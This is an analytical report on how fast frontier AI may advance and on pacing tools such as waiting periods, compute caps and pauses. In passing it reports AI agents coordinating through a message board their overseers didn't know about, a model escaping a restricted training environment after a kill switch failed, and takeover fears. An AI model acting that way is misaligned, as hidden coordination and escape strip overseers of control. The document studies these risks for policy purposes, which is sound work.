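The forecasts span about 16 months, although they draw on much the same evidence. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, makes the full model's forecast later. Three months earlier, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance under even the most bullish version. The paper calls its attempt to explain why the model had been wrong highly preliminary.

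Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, instead predicted progress that was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. Other forecasters have also moved their dates closer, but not all to 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months, while podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

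Much of this disagreement is about whether the recent speed-up was a single jump or the start of a feedback loop. Three writers at Scheme, whose argument Globaia summarises, note that both explanations fit METR's data. One unusually large training run could have caused a jump. If today's doubled pace continues, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate, so an advance that used to take a year will take six months. In the AI Futures model, 2027 brings four to five years of progress, and the same advance takes 10 to 13 weeks.

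There is good evidence for at least a temporary speed-up, but the evidence for a loop is weak because it covers one company and mostly tasks with clear answers, and the faster period has lasted only about a year. A few more releases at Fable 5.2's rate of improvement would make a single jump a much less plausible explanation.

### Three schedules built from the stages

The stage times from earlier sections give a range for how quickly one generation of models can follow another. These schedules begin with pretraining and assume that the cluster, data and RL tasks are ready.

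| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 21 days | 60 days | 95 days |
| RL after pretraining | 13 days | 30 days | 46 days |
| **Ready for internal use** | **34 days** | **90 days** | **141 days** |
| Tests and safeguards before release | 7 days | 21 days | 120 days |
| **General release** | **41 days** | **111 days** | **261 days** |
| Between releases, with two models in progress | 21 days | 56 days | 131 days |
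| Five generations, same length each | 170 days | 450 days | 705 days |
| Five generations, each 30% shorter than the last | 94 days | 250 days | 391 days |

The low figure for pretraining comes from Microsoft AI's run, the central one from Elon Musk's estimate for a 10-trillion-parameter model, and the high one from GPT-4's run. A six-month pretraining run would add about 85 days to the high schedule.

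The RL estimates assume 1,000 updates. The low estimate of 13 days is enough for million-token rollouts if training can use rollouts up to eight updates old. The high estimate of 46 days allows for a one-day experiment in every rollout, with larger batches and a stricter limit on how old rollouts can be. There is no good public figure for a typical frontier RL run, so the central estimate of 30 days is a guess.

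The low figure for testing, seven days, is consistent with 2025 reports that OpenAI had cut its tests to days. The central figure is the minimum gap for GPT-6 Astra, and the high figure is the four months that Anthropic's Mythos-class models waited for general release. The five-generation rows exclude testing time because they assume that each model starts helping with the next as soon as its training ends. These rows also assume that every model needs its predecessor and a full pretraining run.

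With two models in progress, the central schedule gives a release every 56 days, which is slightly faster than OpenAI's average of 61 days and Anthropic's of 69. The match is reasonable, but a longer schedule with more models in progress would give the same interval.

Waiting for a new cluster could add more time than any single stage in the table. The first chips at Colossus 2 took almost eight months to get running, and large American sites take 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. A generation that needs a site where construction hasn't started would therefore probably miss the central schedule by months. The low schedule also requires a model small enough to train in three weeks on the chips already available.

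Shorter generations don't by themselves mean faster progress. At Anthropic's recent rate of 29 index points a year, a generation adds about 3 points in the low schedule, 7 in the central one and 11 in the high one. A 10-point milestone takes 126 days in all three. It comes sooner only if the developer learns something from each finished model that it couldn't have learned while waiting.

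## How much time people have to respond

The response window is the time between the first sign that a capability exists or is coming and its use at scale. In that time, people have to notice the sign, decide what to do and do it:

time to spare = response window − (noticing + deciding + acting)

If the result is negative, the response comes too late. In the central schedule above, pretraining takes 60 days, RL 30 and testing 21. If testers find a dangerous ability as soon as pretraining ends, they have 30 days before the company can use the finished model and 51 before customers can. If they find it only in the final tests, the company may already be using the model, and customers will get it within 21 days.

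### Noticing, deciding and acting

The shortest response time on record is a target that OpenAI set itself in August 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity in a training run or test. If staff can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the run. An hour is quick for people, but in that time one copy of a model writing 50 tokens a second can produce about 135,000 words, and a large run has thousands of copies.

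The hour also starts only when a monitor detects something. Before the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. OpenAI had been closely monitoring only its highest-risk work. Attempts to stop a model can also fail. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a kill switch didn't work when a model got out of a restricted training environment in September.

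Outsiders usually learn of a new capability or safety incident after the developer does. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A worrying test result doesn't by itself count as an incident, so developers may not have to report a new capability under either deadline.

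Deciding can take from days to months. OpenAI needed two weeks to get from preliminary evidence about Astra's cybersecurity abilities to a firm conclusion. Agreement across the industry is slower. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development (discussed in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Four months later, Anthropic announced a first, experimental waiting period. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that part of the difficulty is that nobody has agreed on what "pacing" would mean in practice.

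Laws take the longest. Most of the SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill on frontier AI, would take effect 18 months after enactment, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitors alert staff after detecting suspicious activity (target) | 30 minutes |
| Staff clear the alert or pause the run (target) | 30 more minutes |
| A developer reports an incident under SB 53 | 24 hours or 15 days |
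| OpenAI confirmed Astra's cybersecurity level | 14 days |
| SB 53 took effect after the governor signed it | 3 months |
| Anthropic announced a waiting period after the employees' letter | 4 months |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act would start after becoming law | 18 months |

If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would take effect eighteen months later, in July 2028. That is enough time for six generations of models in the central schedule, or about ten releases at one every 56 days. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of badly aligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

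A government could act sooner if it chose a simpler measure. Lifland and colleagues think the US could, with almost no preparation, require companies to slow down, for example by ordering them to use all their computing power to serve customers. That would remove most of the time needed to act, but Congress or the president would still have to decide to do it.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused RL on its latest deployment models for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (2026), the largest planned frontier RL run stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. The reasons were the break-in at Hugging Face and the early test results for Astra. Forlini describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had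 paused any part of development over safety.

The pause didn't delay the next release. Sam Altman said that it would affect later models and that he still expected a new one soon, as 刘 (2026) reports in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. A pause in training affects only models that haven't finished training, so it can take months to affect release dates.

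In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models. TechSpot links this pause to the escape from a training environment on 20 September, which was separate from the July incident.

Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. Anthropic therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

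Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also 70% of the 60 days that pretraining takes in the central schedule. But outsiders can't easily tell how far a delay sets a company back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. 刘 reports similar doubts about OpenAI's August pause, including a suspicion that companies could use safety as an excuse for disappointing training runs. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions because they can see how a company is using its chips.

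### How a waiting period works

A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to make later models more capable. The developer can still test the model and, depending on the rules, sell it or use it for other work. The waiting period is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei describes it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop."

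The version he wants in law would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially. Lifland quotes the proposal as covering models with "significantly greater capabilities". Anthropic's version lasts 14 days and applies to each model that advances the frontier.

A rule that sets a waiting period must also define when the period starts and what counts as a new model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. Staff may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the period ends, though they can keep training it. If the wait blocked training as well, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints, and better methods would accumulate unused.

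Under this rule, a developer that files a checkpoint every week and has to wait 14 days can always use a version that is two to three weeks old. To stop companies from dividing a large improvement into many small ones, annawang proposes comparing each new checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. An auditor could also release a checkpoint early in an emergency, for example to counter a model that is already causing damage.

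Fourteen days is enough for about one careful round of tests, while 60 to 90 days would leave time for several rounds and an outside review. Some problems may take even longer to find. OpenAI's agents used their message board for months before the company found out, and two weeks of testing might not have revealed it. annawang therefore suggests starting with a 10-day wait and possibly raising it to 90 days, because problems in more capable models are harder to find in a short test.

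### How much time waiting would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much waiting periods would delay later milestones. Its estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the group's latest forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

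| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | – |

All of these are central estimates with wide uncertainty. The two sets of figures are consistent, but they come from the same model, so their consistency is weak evidence that either is right.

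The delays are small because staff continue their research during each wait with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. If work on each generation could not proceed without its predecessor, five waits of 60 days would add 300 days instead of 126.

The delays grow for later milestones because the same number of days makes a bigger difference when progress is faster:

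capability gap = pace of progress × waiting period

At Anthropic's recent rate of 29 index points a year, a model that is 60 days old is about 5 points behind the newest one. If progress became four times as fast, a model of that age would be 19 points behind. A waiting period therefore does little at first and slows research more as the feedback loop gets stronger.

Even so, the estimated gains are much smaller than Amodei hopes for. He wrote in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day wait would gain about four months. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is much harsher about the 14-day version. Häggström supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of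 rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and the estimates in the table are lower still.

### Why a six-week delay costs only two or three days

By the AI Futures Project's estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland gives the main reason, which is that research continues in the meantime. A rough calculation shows how this can turn six weeks into a few days:

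progress lost ≈ days the model is late × extra research speed it would have provided

If the delayed model would make research 8% faster than the model it replaces, going without it for 42 days loses 8% of 42 days, or about 3.4 days of progress. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasts had AI speeding up research 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November, which is growth of about 8% every six weeks.

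Starting later also shortens the run, because the run can use newer methods. If methods improve 3× a year, a 60-day run that starts six weeks later needs only 53 days for the same result. If they improve 10× a year, it needs 46. The model is then 28 to 35 days late instead of 42, and the loss falls to between 2.2 and 2.8 days. Anthropic can also use the chips set aside for pretraining to run experiments or do more RL on its existing models.

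This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's, and its result depends on how good the delayed model is. If the model would make research 30% faster, the loss would be 8 to 11 days. If all research stopped for six weeks, the loss would be the full 42 days. Lifland thinks the group's figure is slightly too low.

A delay can be expensive for a company and still hardly change when a dangerous capability arrives. Customers may get the next model a month late, and a competitor may take the lead. A 14-day waiting period would probably cost Anthropic less in sales than a month-long delay, but it would apply to every new frontier model, so its effects would add up.

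Anthropic's stated purpose for the six-week delay was to protect its model weights and improve alignment, so lost capability is not the only measure of the delay's effect. If that work succeeds, the next model will be safer for as long as it is used, even if the delay barely slows research.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The estimates come from a model of a feedback loop that has only just started, if at all. One of the model's assumptions affects them particularly strongly. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant that treats one research skill separately, the ability to judge whether a measured improvement will be useful in the real world. AI may learn this skill more slowly because it is hard to score automatically.

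When that skill improved by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the AI Futures Project's model, AI could do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. When it improved by 0.5 standard deviations, the date moved to February 2029. That 20-month difference is at least four times the delay that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would cause.

It would also determine whether a law that takes effect slowly could help. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would start about a year after the earlier date but seven months before the later one. The gap Naam found between benchmark forecasts and companies' internal records is also some reason to expect the later date.

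The estimates also depend on how much of the recent acceleration came from AI. METR tentatively attributed 80% of it to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips as well. Counting that separately reduces AI's share to less than half. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

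software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling labour alone, counting work by both people and AI, makes progress 1.46 times as fast. Doubling research computing alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. If Tadepalli is right, a rule that gives researchers slightly older AI will slow progress less than expected, and a limit on research computing is more useful.

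The model also leaves out how companies would respond to a rule. Only Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait, so its competitors can still use new models immediately. A company might also release smaller improvements more often to stay below the threshold that triggers a new wait. Both would make the real delay shorter than the estimate.

### Limiting the computing used for research

Another way to slow AI development is to cap the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing in capability research and 19% in serving customers. Under a cap of about 20%, the share for serving customers rises to 51%, and more computing goes to safety research.

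A rough check with Greenblatt's formula supports the estimate of a year. Going from 64% to 15% leaves less than a quarter of the original research computing. If labour stays the same, progress falls to about 52% of its former speed. But the cap also covers AI agents that do capability research, so labour would fall too. If it fell by as much as computing, progress would drop to 23% of its former speed. Under these two assumptions, work that takes six months at full speed would take 12 to 26 months, a delay of 6 to 20 months.

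A cap works only if outsiders can check it. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system in which the company logs every job on its chips, including the user, the chip-hours and the code or data involved. Software and people then sort the jobs into capability research and other work. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it says aren't capability research. An independent auditor would check everything.

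Dean and Larsen worry most that a company could compute outside the audited clusters or label capability research as something else. They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tries to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company that reports using 15%, the cap, could be using 21%, which is 40% more than allowed.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would prefer to have both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long run. Their waits would also be much longer than Amodei's. Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

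*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers taking computing from customers for safety research, which leaves capability dates unchanged. Much of this debate assumes that the computing has to come from capability research. In Gan's economic model, if development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, early investment in safety reduces it to 51%, and a starting risk of 25% falls to 14%. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

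If that result held in reality, slowing capability research would add almost nothing. But the model limits how long a regulator can delay any capability, so it can't show what a delay of several years would do. A 51% chance of catastrophe is also a poor reason to continue at full speed.

### Slow down, or stop?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

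In his view, a slowdown has become useful only recently. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for longer would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later systems. Current models can do both. The same reasoning also supports continuing to build models, since developers can study a new kind of failure only in a model capable of it.

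The AI Futures Project wants governments to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Pausing first would allow more time and show China that the US was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, the US would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

The main disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that the right choices can make it very small. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The US doesn't have a lead of many years over China, so a slowdown that long would need China's agreement. Nobody has good evidence for either estimate, but if Lifland is right, a waiting period of two weeks or even three months looks almost irrelevant.

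They also disagree about when to stop a particular model. Amodei would let the government block training or deployment when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that this kind of rule may take effect too late, because nobody knows exactly how quickly a company could stop. Researchers also don't yet know how to make a convincing argument that a very capable model is safe, so commercial pressure could push auditors towards approving it anyway. A cap on computing doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe, but it slows both safe and dangerous work.

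Pausing at the wrong time could waste the opportunity. Leicht thinks halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can predict exactly when extra time will be most valuable, and that a pause that ends too early might not provide more time later and could even reduce it. It recommends limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more. The AI Futures Project replies that progress may soon be too fast for anyone to wait for better information. A pause of a few months might come too early, but an 18-month legislative process that starts too late can't make up the lost time.

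Whether a pause is feasible depends mostly on politics. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and an international agreement, though less so about domestic regulation. But it notes that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that frontier AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Governments that control the chips have an unusually practical way to enforce an agreement.

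### Would slowing down let China catch up?

Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a 60-day waiting period that delayed superintelligence by 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. A cap that delayed it by a year would use up all of it.

If US companies slowed down, Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too. They learn partly by training on the output of American models, and they may also steal weights or methods. Lifland and colleagues point out that a US slowdown would leave Chinese companies less to copy.

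Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US also has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research. One leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The US lab could therefore slow down considerably and still keep pace.

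By Greenblatt's formula, the 15% cap would reduce research speed to 52% of its previous level if labour stayed the same. A US lab that was 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese competitor would then be almost level with it. Because the cap would also reduce AI labour, the US lab would probably end up slower. The US might therefore lose its lead under a 15% cap but keep it under a looser one.

Parrack acknowledges that China could pool its computing power for a single developer, and that export controls on chips could fail. But he argues that rushing can also waste time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A slower pace would also give US companies time to protect their models from theft, which could quickly erase their lead.

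### Lost benefits and stockpiled chips

A pause would also postpone whatever good AI can do. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears the delay would be very long, because rapid progress depends on investors' enthusiasm and restarting might be difficult if a pause ended that enthusiasm. He thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of human extinction.

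KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it very unlikely that people would go an extremely long time without restarting AI development, because they won't forget such a useful technology. Her argument is stronger when people have already seen a technology's benefits, and more than a billion people now use AI. But it doesn't rule out a funding slump of several years. A cap on research computing reduces the loss, since customers can use existing models more while work on new ones slows.

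Chips could also pile up during a pause and lead to a burst of progress afterwards. Suppose a developer stops large training runs for six months but keeps buying chips and doing research. Its computing power grows 4× a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and its training methods become 3× as efficient each year. After six months, it has twice the computing power and its methods are 1.7 times as efficient. A training run that would have taken 90 days now takes 26, if all the chips can work on it together. This makes up 64 days of the six-month delay, so the model still arrives about four months late.

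The developer could instead train for the full 90 days and produce a much stronger model than it planned. The jump in capability from one model to the next would be larger, and people would have no intermediate models to learn from. This may be a more serious problem than the lost delay, because people might first see a new capability when it is already well developed.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that such a burst happens only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if developers can then recover most of the progress they would otherwise have made. A government can prevent a sudden end by raising a cap gradually, and it can make catching up harder by limiting research and chip purchases as well as large training runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better methods come from experiments that need chips. In its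 model, halving the growth of computing also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. At METR's April doubling time, going from 8-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks would then take 600 days instead of 300. The calculation excludes the possibility that AI research could keep accelerating without more chips, which would leave people the least time to respond.
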